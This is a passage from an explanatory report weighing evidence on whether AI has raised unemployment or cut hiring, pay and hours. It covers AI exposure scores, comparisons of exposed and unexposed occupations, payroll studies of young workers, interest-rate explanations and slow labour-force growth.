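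### Disruption without lasting mass unemployment

Someone can expect AI to change the labour market and still reject the forecasts of mass unemployment. In October 2026 Berger wrote that he was "reasonably confident" AI would not cause persistent mass unemployment, by which he meant unemployment on the scale of 2009–13 or worse, lasting more than five years. American unemployment averaged nearly 9% from 2009 to 2013.

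He was equally confident that AI would cause large and often painful disruption. He expects some workers to lose pay or have to change occupation, while many new opportunities open up elsewhere. But he thinks most of the change will happen within occupations, with people keeping their job titles but having to learn different tasks. He expects recessions to remain the main cause of changes in unemployment.

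Berger's view fits the present figures well, but so do several others. It also overlaps with Amodei's forecast. If a recession in 2029 led firms to replace many workers with AI, unemployment could reach 10% and then come down within three years as those workers found other jobs. That would match both the level Amodei forecast and Berger's view that high unemployment would not last.

Berger gives little evidence for his long-run view, and he advises readers not to trust confident predictions about the labour market, including his own. His view depends on people continuing to find paid work, which is likely while AI has large gaps in its abilities. If those gaps close within a few years, his view will depend on scarce computing power, a preference for human service, or laws that reserve work for people.

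His claims about the recent past are better supported. He judges that AI's average effect on the labour market has been very small so far, and that AI explains some, but not all, of the rise in unemployment among young graduates.

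## Whether unemployment has risen more in jobs exposed to AI

If AI is displacing workers, unemployment should rise first among people whose work AI can do. This rise could easily be hidden in the national rate, because the most exposed occupations employ only a small share of workers. Economists have therefore compared unemployment in occupations that AI can affect with unemployment in those it mostly cannot. They have found that unemployment has risen faster in exposed occupations by some measures and more slowly by others.

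### How exposure scores work

An AI exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Most scores rely on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and abilities each occupation involves.

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published one widely used exposure score in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) describes their method. They asked roughly 2,000 online gig workers how closely each AI application on a list, such as image recognition, related to each ability in O*NET. An occupation's score combines the ratings for its abilities, with more weight on those that matter most in the job. Genetic counsellors and financial examiners are among the most exposed workers, and dancers and construction helpers are among the least.

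Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors rated tasks instead of abilities. Human raters, and separately the AI model GPT-4, judged whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, would at least halve the time a task takes. A task scores 1 if the LLM alone would do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average over its tasks. If an occupation has 20 tasks, of which 8 score 1 and 6 score 0.5, its exposure is

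(8 + 0.5 × 6) / 20 = 0.55

Mathematicians score 1 and dishwashers score 0.

Neither score distinguishes between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. If AI halves the time an accountant needs for most tasks, her firm could employ fewer accountants or take on more clients. Both scores also predate AI agents that can complete long tasks on their own, so a new score might rank occupations differently.

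Exposure is also different from use. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, compared exposure scores with data on how people use Anthropic's Claude and found little correlation, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. Coding dominated the Claude conversations. According to a separate Brookings research review, several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. Lawyers and doctors may also use AI less than their scores suggest, because mistakes and privacy breaches have serious consequences in their work.

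### Comparing the most and least exposed workers

Most studies use a method called difference in differences. They measure how much unemployment rose in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release and subtract the rise in less exposed occupations:

estimated effect = rise in exposed jobs − rise in less exposed jobs

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. The result measures AI's effect only if unemployment in the two groups would have risen by the same amount without AI.

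Eckhardt and Goldschlag applied this comparison to the household survey behind the unemployment rate, using the Felten score to divide occupations into five equal groups. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose less in the most exposed group (0.30 percentage points) than in the least exposed (0.94 points).

Most of that advantage had disappeared a year later. SIEPR updated the same analysis in July 2026 and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 among the least exposed. SIEPR concludes that the labour market has softened broadly, without a particular problem in exposed jobs. But if both studies start from the same 2022 baseline, unemployment rose by almost half a point among the most exposed workers after early 2025 and fell slightly among the least exposed. The margin of error for a group that is a fifth of the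 labour force is more than twice the national one, so this change is barely large enough to take seriously.

The Budget Lab at Yale looked at the jobs that unemployed people used to do. If AI were displacing workers, a growing share of the unemployed should come from exposed occupations. The Lab found no such trend in the 33 months from ChatGPT's release to August 2025. The shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs also stayed steady. This approach would detect mass displacement, but the Lab acknowledges that it could miss losses confined to a few occupations.

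Ozkan and Sullivan (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found the opposite pattern over much the same period. In *Is AI Contributing to Rising Unemployment?*, they compared occupations' AI exposure and actual AI adoption with the change in their unemployment since 2022. A summary of the paper gives a correlation of 0.47 for exposure and 0.57 for adoption. About a third (0.57²) of the variation in how much unemployment rose is therefore associated with differences in adoption. The correlations do not show how large the rises were or what caused them. Ozkan and Sullivan wrote that the country "may be witnessing the early stages of AI-driven job displacement" (quoted in CFO Brew, 2025).

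### Combining exposure with adoption

The strongest evidence of an effect on unemployment comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board. The paper uses household survey data up to May 2026 and a version of the Eloundou score to group workers by the share of their tasks that AI could speed up. Since the end of 2022, unemployment has risen by 1.4 percentage points in the top group, where that share is at least 75%, by 0.6 points in the next group, and by 0.4 points in the two lowest.

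The top group includes software developers, bookkeepers and data entry clerks, but makes up only 4% of the labour force. Even if AI caused the whole 1-percentage-point difference between this group and the lowest two, it would have added only 0.04 percentage points to the national unemployment rate.

Ahn and Carollo also measured adoption, using the share of an industry's job advertisements that list AI skills. The measure is imperfect because a firm can use AI without advertising for those skills, but it matches a Census Bureau survey of AI use fairly well. They then grouped workers by whether their exposure and their industry's adoption were above or below average.

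Unemployment rose by slightly less than 1 point where exposure to AI and adoption of it were both high, by about 0.5 point where exposure was high but adoption was low, and by 0.4 point where both were low. Exposed workers therefore did worse in industries that were adopting AI, as one would expect if AI was part of the cause.

Workers with high exposure and high adoption make up 24% of the labour force. If AI caused the entire excess rise in their unemployment rate, just under 0.6 percentage points, it added at most 0.14 points to the national rate, or about 240,000 people. This is similar to Ahn and Carollo's own estimate that LLMs have raised the natural rate of unemployment (the rate when the economy is neither booming nor in a slump) by about 0.2 points, "albeit with considerable uncertainty".

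Almost all of the extra unemployment came from slower hiring. Between 2012 and 2026, about 0.7% of workers with high exposure and high adoption became unemployed in an average month (s), and about 23% of the unemployed in this group found work (f). These rates imply an unemployment rate of 3%, using the formula u = s / (s + f). For unemployment to reach 4% without any extra job losses, the job-finding rate would have to fall by about a quarter, to 17%. Slower hiring fits Amodei's expectation that firms will hire less before they dismiss anyone, but it also fits another cause that Ahn and Carollo suggest, uncertainty about AI and the economy. Job-finding in this group began to recover in the first half of 2026.

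### Following workers who actually use AI

An exposure score cannot show whether a particular firm uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a survey of Danish workers to find out. It covers 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and office clerks. The latest round, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly official records of pay, hours and employment.

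This let Humlum and Vestergaard compare people who used chatbots with people in similar jobs who did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no measurable effect on pay or hours up to December 2024, even among people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not hired fewer people or let more people go than other workplaces.

The study also suggests that comparisons based on exposure alone might wrongly attribute falls in employment to AI. In Denmark, as in the United States, employment of young workers fell in exposed occupations. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms using chatbots were not responsible for the fall, because employment of young workers changed no differently in those firms than in others.

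This does not completely rule out AI as the cause, because AI can reduce employment at firms that have not adopted it. A translation agency that has never used a chatbot can still lose clients to one, and a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon. A comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss both effects.

Large effects were unlikely because the chatbots of 2024 saved people little time. In the first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), chatbots saved users an average of 3% of their working time. If employers had cut hours by that full amount, the fall would have been not far above 2%, the smallest fall that the later version could rule out. Most users instead spent the time they saved on other tasks. Such a small saving gives employers little reason to dismiss anyone, though they might have reason to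 if AI saved 50% of people's time.

### What began before ChatGPT

Unemployment in jobs exposed to AI started to rise before ChatGPT was released. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used state unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025, which sort everyone claiming benefits into 22 broad groups by their last occupation. They compared the number of claimants with the number of people employed in each group to estimate "unemployment risk", the chance that a worker in that occupation would be claiming benefits in a given month.

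Unemployment risk is usually 20–80% lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The gap widened during the pandemic, when many office workers could work from home. It began to narrow in early 2022, and in some quarters between 2023 and 2025 it disappeared. Among the most exposed workers, unemployment risk reached a low point in early 2022 and was already rising when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It then levelled off.

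Studies that treat November 2022 as the start of AI's effect, and compare average unemployment before and after that date, count the earlier rise as an effect of AI. Because the rise began before then, it is also hard to attribute the first part of it to AI. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, became publicly available in June 2022, but that cannot explain why unemployment risk also rose among office staff, engineers and lawyers. If employers had been cutting jobs because they expected better AI, risk should have kept rising as the technology improved.

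Frank and colleagues suggest several other causes:

- The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022.
- Vacancies for software developers, which had soared during the pandemic, peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply.
- From 2022, a change in US tax law made firms spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it at once.
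- The spread of remote work may have made firms less willing to hire beginners.

They tested the first explanation with a statistical model. In a version that assumed interest rates affect exposed and unexposed jobs equally, unemployment risk in exposed jobs rose strongly after ChatGPT's release. The apparent effect of ChatGPT disappeared once the model dropped that assumption. In a simpler version of the model, unemployment risk was 66% lower in a fully exposed occupation than in an unexposed one when interest rates were zero, but only 19% lower when rates were 5%.

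This does not prove that interest rates were responsible. The Federal Reserve's main rate was above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release and stayed high long afterwards, so the two causes are hard to separate in the data. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that a study which dates AI's effect to November 2022 cannot distinguish it from the effect of rising interest rates. A future fall in rates would provide a better test, because the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs should widen again if rates were the main cause.

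Their attempt to date the change precisely is less convincing. They searched each series for months in which its average level shifted. They found shifts in April 2020, April 2021 and April 2022 at every level of exposure, and further shifts between April and June 2023 in the three most exposed groups. But their method required at least 12 months between shifts. After the one in April 2022, it could not place another before April 2023, so it could not have found a separate shift at ChatGPT's release. The low point in early 2022, which is visible in the unemployment risk data themselves, is better evidence for an early start.

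Frank and colleagues found a similar pattern among recent graduates, many of whom cannot claim benefits and so do not appear in the insurance records. In LinkedIn data, 2021 and 2022 graduates were already entering the most exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates months before ChatGPT's release. They were also entering well-paid jobs of all kinds at lower rates, which suggests a problem wider than AI.

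The national pattern does not hold in California, Washington and Alaska, where unemployment risk in computer and mathematical jobs rose after ChatGPT's release, so AI may have contributed there. But California's figures are unreliable because the state reported no claimants from these jobs in 48 of the 70 months from January 2020. The California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) describes a project with the state's employment department to track claims by AI exposure, which could provide better evidence.

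### Why the results conflict

The table compares the estimates from the household survey. A positive difference means that unemployment rose more among exposed workers.

| Exposure score | Workers compared | Period | Rise in exposed group | Rise in comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felten | Most exposed fifth with least exposed fifth | 2022 to early 2025 | 0.30 | 0.94 | −0.64 |
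| Felten | Most exposed fifth with least exposed fifth | 2022 to 2026 | 0.77 | 0.85 | −0.08 |
| Eloundou, rated by GPT-4 | Most exposed fifth with everyone else | 2022–23 to 2024–25 | | | about +0.2 |
| Eloundou, rated by GPT-4 | Most exposed 4% with the two least exposed groups | End of 2022 to May 2026 | 1.4 | 0.4 | +1.0 |
| Eloundou, plus adoption | High exposure and adoption with low exposure and adoption | End of 2022 to May 2026 | just under 1 | 0.4 | just under +0.6 |

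The result depends partly on which exposure score is used. Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated their analysis with four other scores and got broadly similar results, but with two of them, unemployment rose slightly more in exposed jobs. An LLM had rated the tasks for both of those scores. One was the Eloundou score in the table, and the other gave a difference of about 0.3 point.

The measured rise also depends on how many workers are counted as exposed. Suppose unemployment rose one percentage point more among the most exposed 4% of workers than among everyone else. A study of the most exposed fifth would find an extra rise of only 0.2 point (4 / 20 × 1), because the other workers in that fifth would dilute the effect. This is about what Eckhardt and Goldschlag found with the Eloundou score. Their result and Ahn and Carollo's may therefore reflect the same rise in unemployment among a small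 group of workers.

Results also depend on whether a study measures changes in percentage points or in per cent. Between 2012 and 2026, unemployment averaged 7.6% in Ahn and Carollo's least exposed group and 3.7% in their most exposed group. If both rates rose by 0.8 percentage points, the increase would be equal in points, but in per cent it would be 11% for the least exposed group and 22% for the most exposed.

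Even equal percentage-point rises in unemployment are unusual, because unemployment in less exposed jobs normally rises more in a slowdown, as Ahn and Carollo note. In an ordinary slowdown, the least exposed workers in SIEPR's 2026 figures would probably have done clearly worse than exposed workers. Something therefore seems to have hurt exposed workers more than usual, though it may have been interest rates or earlier over-hiring rather than AI.

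The choice of base year can greatly change the result. In the records that Frank and colleagues used, unemployment risk in 2022 was unusually low in almost every occupation, so later years look bad in comparison. Most of the increase in risk disappears if those years are compared with 2015–19 instead.

| Occupation group | Exposure | Risk, 2015–19 | Risk, 2022 | Risk, 2023–25 | Change from 2022 | Change from 2015–19 |
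|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 0.74 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% | +87% | +19% |
| Office and administrative | 0.60 | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.2% | +22% | −3% |
| Business and financial | 0.52 | 3.1% | 1.9% | 2.7% | +39% | −15% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.49 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | +47% | −14% |
| Construction | 0.07 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 8.8% | +5% | −25% |

In the longer comparison, only three of the 22 occupation groups had a higher risk in 2023–25 than in 2015–19: computer and mathematical jobs, legal jobs, and arts and entertainment. All three are among the six groups most exposed to AI. AI could have caused these increases, but computer jobs also went through the pandemic's largest hiring boom and the correction that followed, and the risk in the other two groups rose by only about 7%.

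The effects of over-hiring are hard to separate from those of AI because over-hiring happened in many of the same occupations. Suppose a software company had 100 developers in 2019, hired 50 more during the pandemic and dismissed 30 of them in 2023. Those 30 would appear in the data as exposed workers who lost their jobs after ChatGPT's release, even if the company had never used AI. Brookings lists other differences between occupations that could mislead in the same way, including how easily people can work remotely, how much employers depend on immigrants and how much tariffs hurt them.

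Evidence from later years should be easier to interpret, because the effects of events in 2022 ought to fade while AI improves. SIEPR reports that, once researchers allow for other causes, payroll data show a notable fall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs only from 2024. AI more plausibly explains a fall that began then than one that began in early 2022.

### People who have no last job

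All these comparisons classify unemployed people by their last job, so a programmer who loses her job counts as an exposed worker. They therefore leave out a computer science graduate who has never found a job, even if AI is the reason nobody hired her.

After Ahn and Carollo filled in missing occupations from people's other survey interviews, about 5% of the unemployed still had none, nearly all of them new to the labour force. But people without a recorded occupation account for about 0.2 point of the 0.7-point rise in unemployment between November 2022 and May 2026.

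Ahn and Carollo also tried including these people by assigning them the average exposure of similar workers who had worked in only one month of the survey. This put many of them in the least exposed group, which changed that group's rise in unemployment from 0.4 to 0.9 point and cut the gap between the most and least exposed workers by about half. Ahn and Carollo say their overall conclusions hold either way, since unemployment still rose most in the most exposed group. But the method cannot show which jobs these people wanted. A graduate who applied only for programming jobs might be counted as having a low-exposure occupation such as waiting tables.

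AI has probably had only a small effect on the national unemployment rate so far. The Dallas Fed found that the share of employed young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. Neither layoffs nor slower job-finding among the unemployed explained the fall. Fort Worth Inc. reported that even if every missing job had meant one more unemployed person, the national rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage point.

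Classifying unemployed people by their last job would also be misleading if displaced workers were moving into shadow jobs. Suppose AI replaces an insurance clerk, who becomes a care assistant and later loses that job too. The survey would count her as an unemployed care assistant. If the reserve of shadow jobs ran out, part of the resulting unemployment would therefore appear in occupations with low exposure to AI, and the comparison could show no effect from AI as mass unemployment began.

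### Effects that reach both groups

A comparison between two groups can only detect a difference between them. If AI raises unemployment by a points in exposed jobs and b points in other jobs, the comparison will show an effect of a − b, which is zero whenever a and b are equal, however large they are.

Competition for jobs could make unemployment rise equally in both groups. Suppose there are 10 million exposed workers and 10 million less exposed workers, and AI displaces 100,000 of the exposed workers. Half of them stay unemployed. The other half take jobs in restaurants and shops that would otherwise have gone to less exposed workers, who become unemployed instead. Unemployment rises by half a percentage point in both groups, so comparing them gives an estimated effect of zero, even though AI has put 100,000 more people out of work.

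AI could even harm only the less exposed workers. In an example from Eckhardt and Goldschlag, a firm employs one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI automates a third of the skilled worker's tasks, and she uses the time to do a colleague's work. The firm then dismisses the colleague, whose job was not exposed to AI. To check for this, Eckhardt and Goldschlag looked at total employment in industries with many exposed workers and found that it had grown steadily since the pandemic.

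A fall in consumer spending like the one in the Citrini scenario would also affect both groups, because laid-off office workers would spend less in restaurants and on home repairs. Building data centres, by contrast, creates work for electricians and builders, which lowers unemployment in jobs with little exposure and can make AI look more harmful to exposed workers than it is.

The national unemployment rate includes all these effects, so it limits how large a hidden effect could be. It rose by only 0.4 percentage points between November 2022 and November 2026. For AI to have added much more, something else must have reduced unemployment at the same time. But the national rate, like the comparisons by exposure, leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for work.

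## Whether the losses fall outside the unemployment rate

If AI mainly reduces hiring, pay and hours, displacement could be well under way while unemployment stays at 4%. A firm that used to hire ten trainees a year and now hires four has not dismissed anyone, and the six people it would have hired may take different work, stay at university or give up looking, so they would not be counted as unemployed.

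### The payroll study of young workers

The best-known evidence for this view comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 25 million American workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to September 2025, at firms that appeared in the data every month. About 300,000 of them were aged 22 to 25. The household survey behind the unemployment rate reaches only about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to track young workers by occupation.

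The three Stanford economists used the Eloundou score to divide occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, and divided workers into six age groups. In the most exposed occupations, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers grew by 6–9%. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by almost 20%.

Such a fall could reflect which firms young people work for. If software companies cut all their hiring when interest rates rose, young people in exposed jobs would suffer even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared jobs within the same firm. For each age group, they fitted a model of this form:

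log(expected employment) = a(firm, exposure group) + b(firm, month) + c(exposure group, month)

The first term is the usual size of each exposure group at the firm, and the second is anything that affects the whole firm in a given month. The third is how exposed jobs fared relative to the least exposed jobs at the same firms. If a firm cuts its young staff from 100 to 90 in the least exposed jobs and from 100 to 76 in the most exposed, the second term accounts for the 10% cut common to both groups. That leaves a relative decline of 1 − 76/90, or about 16%.

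The study found a decline of this same size for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The estimates for older workers were much smaller and not statistically significant.

The simple employment gap between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI has kept growing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) extends the data to June 2026. Between November 2022 and then, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%.

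The gap comes from weaker hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their employers has fallen at least as much in exposed jobs as in other jobs.

The comparison within firms has weakened, however. The economists improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. Using the first version's sample rules, they now find a relative decline of only about 5% in the most exposed group, down from 11% in August 2025, and it could be due to chance. The decline in the second most exposed group is about 12% and remains significant. The well-known 16% figure is therefore out of date, and the 19% figure does not replace it because it does not account for what happened at each firm.

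Among young workers, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations is 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. It is unclear which figure better measures AI's effect. The adjustment removes part of that effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, but without it the gap would also include any effect of the pandemic on how well prepared recent graduates are.

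The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national picture. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large American Community Survey. The 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources match closely in professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference.

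Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government employment records as a check. Among 22- to 24-year-olds, employment in the most exposed fifth of industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release but held steady in less exposed industries. Hiring fell immediately. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to interest rates and finds that some shifts began around the start of the pandemic.

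Brynjolfsson and his co-authors wrote in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), published on 12 August, that they "do not see widespread, economy-wide job displacement associated with AI". Total employment in their sample grew by 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. They said their data cannot establish how much of the gap for young workers AI caused, though Brynjolfsson had told Fortune (2026) in June that it was "not going away".

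### Whether hiring fell before ChatGPT

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue that rising interest rates are a better explanation. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but they base their argument on 238 million job advertisements that anyone with access to the same commercial database could check. Advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates, and fell sharply for the rest of that year.

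They also doubt that firms could have replaced junior staff so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI didn't release a version of ChatGPT with data protection for companies until the end of that August.

Their other objection is that the age band is so narrow that a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to the young. If an employer has equal numbers of workers in an occupation at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year, the number aged 22 to 25 falls by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and nobody replaces the 22-year-olds who turn 23. Older groups barely change, because younger colleagues age into them.

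The same arithmetic could explain why the gap keeps widening. Suppose hiring of 22-year-olds into exposed jobs fell by a fifth in 2022 and stayed there. The 22–25 group would be 5% smaller after one year, 10% smaller after two and 20% smaller after four, when everyone hired at the old rate would have aged out of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count the widening up to mid-2026 as evidence against interest rates as the cause, since rates peaked long before. But a lasting drop in hiring from 2022 or 2023 could produce that widening without any further effect from AI. In that case, the gap should stop growing by about 2027.

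Data on job advertisements are fairly consistent with a single drop. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that advertisements for AI-exposed occupations began to fall behind those for other occupations before 2022, and that the gap levelled off after 2023. Within exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior roles fell together. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, advertisements for junior roles should have fallen further.

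Sweden offers another way to separate the effect of interest rates from that of ChatGPT, because its central bank began raising rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. A study described in ProMarket examined all the vacancies on the Swedish public employment service's website and found little evidence of an effect from ChatGPT.

Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring. AI makes them easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers may now post more of them with less intention of hiring. Ageing also cannot explain everything, since a similar gap exists among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree.

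In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the Stanford economists replied that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others, such as construction jobs. Both sides rely on research by Gregor Zens and two co-authors. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite its finding that rate rises hit workers in easily automated jobs harder, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use its estimates for individual occupations. Those estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may be a poor guide to how the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

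In their reply, the economists also conceded that the decline in the within-firm comparison became noticeable only in 2024, and that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

### Firms that adopt AI

If AI is reducing junior employment, the decline should be largest at firms that use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, tested this with the online résumés of about 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025.

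Junior employment followed parallel trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms until the end of 2022. Within six quarters, it had fallen by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Adopters lost fewer junior staff than before, but they also hired far fewer. The result held when junior staff were compared with senior staff at the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affected the whole firm equally.

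Adopters employ only about 16% of the workers in the data. If they employ a similar share of all junior staff, a 9% fall in their junior staff amounts to about 1.4% of junior jobs. The national loss could be smaller, because some of those jobs may have moved to competitors. But the estimate could also miss losses at firms whose employees use chatbots without an official project, since those firms don't count as adopters.

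Humlum and Vestergaard found no such difference between Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not. The American firms had gone further by recruiting specialists, which may explain the contrast. But junior employment at those firms began to fall in early 2023, when AI could do little of a junior employee's job unaided. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon. If firms expected too much, some of the hiring would come back.

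Firms can also keep hiring but change what the job involves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge which ones AI could speed up. Average exposure is the sum of w × e over all types of job, where w is a job's share of advertisements and e is its exposure. A change in the average therefore has three parts:

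change = Σ(Δw × e) + Σ(w × Δe) + Σ(Δw × Δe)

Suppose half of all job advertisements are for copywriters, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for sales staff, with an exposure of 0.4, so the average is 0.6. Copywriters' share then falls to 40%, and their exposure falls to 0.7 because employers ask for less drafting and more contact with clients. The average drops to 0.52. The shift towards sales staff contributes −0.04 to the change, the redesign of copywriting −0.05, and the overlap between them +0.01.

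In the actual data, from the third quarter of 2023, shifts in which jobs employers advertised accounted for 52% of the decline in exposure, redesign for 39%, and the overlap between the two for the remaining 9%. Redesign mattered more for junior jobs than for senior ones. So some tasks that AI could do disappeared from jobs that employers still offered, which is much less serious than the jobs themselves disappearing. The study cannot show that AI caused the changes, and average exposure had already peaked in early 2022.

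### Graduates, hours and participation

Before the pandemic, recent graduates almost always had a lower unemployment rate than workers as a whole. In December 2025 their rate was higher, at 5.6% for graduates aged 22 to 27 compared with 4.2% for all workers, according to New York Fed data that Axios reported in April 2026. Graduates still had a lower rate than other people their age, whose unemployment was above 7% in the 2025 figures that Iscenko and Curto Millet cite.

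*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute think tank, attributes much of the weakness to low hiring generally. It found no large job losses from AI in high-tech industries, which employ about a tenth of college-educated workers. Whatever the cause, unemployed graduates are already counted in the national unemployment rate. If roughly 8 million recent graduates are in the labour force, the extra 1.4 percentage points of unemployment among them amount to about 110,000 people, or less than 0.1 percentage point of the national rate.

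Cuts in hours should increase the number of people who work part time but want full-time work. That number fell by 384,000 in November 2026, to 4.5 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It doesn't capture all cuts in hours, because someone whose week shrinks from 45 hours to 38 still counts as full-time. But a study cited by Brookings found that exposure to AI lengthened people's working hours, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out all but very small changes in hours in Denmark.

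If young people gave up looking for work, the participation rate would fall, and most of them would be counted among the people outside the labour force who say they want a job. That group shrank by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million, of whom only 328,000 had stopped looking because they believed no jobs were available. Total participation has hardly changed since January.

These figures would miss a graduate who took a master's degree because nobody would hire her, if she no longer wanted a job while she studied. She would lower the participation rate among young people, but so would someone who had always planned to study. The payroll data suggest that some young people are missing from full-time work. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by 2% among 22- to 25-year-olds but rose in every older group, with the largest increase, 11%, among people aged 35 to 40.

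### Pay in exposed occupations

AI has had little visible effect on pay in exposed jobs. In the ADP data, base salaries have followed similar trends at every level of exposure, including for young workers. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. Tucker found that earnings growth slowed slightly for young workers in exposed industries.

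The ADP figures exclude bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in highly paid exposed jobs. Average pay can also be misleading when hiring falls, because the remaining workers have more experience. Because wages adjust slowly, weaker demand for workers may reduce hiring long before it reduces pay.

Real pay has fallen across the whole economy. Hourly wages grew by 3.0% in the year to November, while prices rose by about 3.7%, according to Rainey. In Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026), Daniel Zhao of the recruitment website Glassdoor says wage growth was the slowest since May 2021. A 0.7% fall in real pay costs workers as much as more than a million job losses at average wages. But inflation explains the fall at least as well as AI does, and pay has not fallen noticeably further in jobs exposed to AI.

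### Slow labour-force growth

An ageing population and low immigration can keep unemployment steady even when employers create few jobs. When fewer people join the labour force, the economy needs fewer new jobs to employ them all. To keep the unemployment rate u constant, employment must grow each month by

(1 − u) × annual growth of the labour force / 12

The labour force grows with the adult population and shrinks when a smaller share of adults work or look for work. The United States has about 276 million adults, of whom 61.8% are in the labour force, and the unemployment rate is 4%. The population growth and ageing figures in the table are illustrative. If retirement lowers participation by 0.2 percentage points a year, the labour force loses about 550,000 people annually.

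| Situation | Growth in adult population | Annual growth of the labour force | Jobs needed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| High immigration, no ageing | 3 million | 1.85 million | 148,000 |
| High immigration, ageing | 3 million | 1.30 million | 104,000 |
| Almost no net immigration, ageing | 1.2 million | 0.19 million | 15,000 |

In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that the previous three months' average growth of 47,000 jobs a month is enough, by most estimates, to stop unemployment rising when net immigration is near zero. Growth has averaged 71,000 a month in 2026. If the economy needed only 15,000 a month to keep unemployment steady, the surplus would lower it by about 0.4 percentage points in a year, close to the actual fall of half a point. These averages are uncertain, though, as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut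 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that revisions had removed 78,000 jobs from September and October, which alone lowered the three-month average by 26,000.

Slow labour-force growth could hide a lot of displacement. Suppose employers would have created 120,000 jobs a month, but AI eliminates 50,000 of them. With high immigration and an ageing population, the remaining 70,000 would be too few and unemployment would rise. With almost no immigration, unemployment would fall even though AI was removing 600,000 jobs a year. A displaced immigrant who left the country would also drop out of the statistics.

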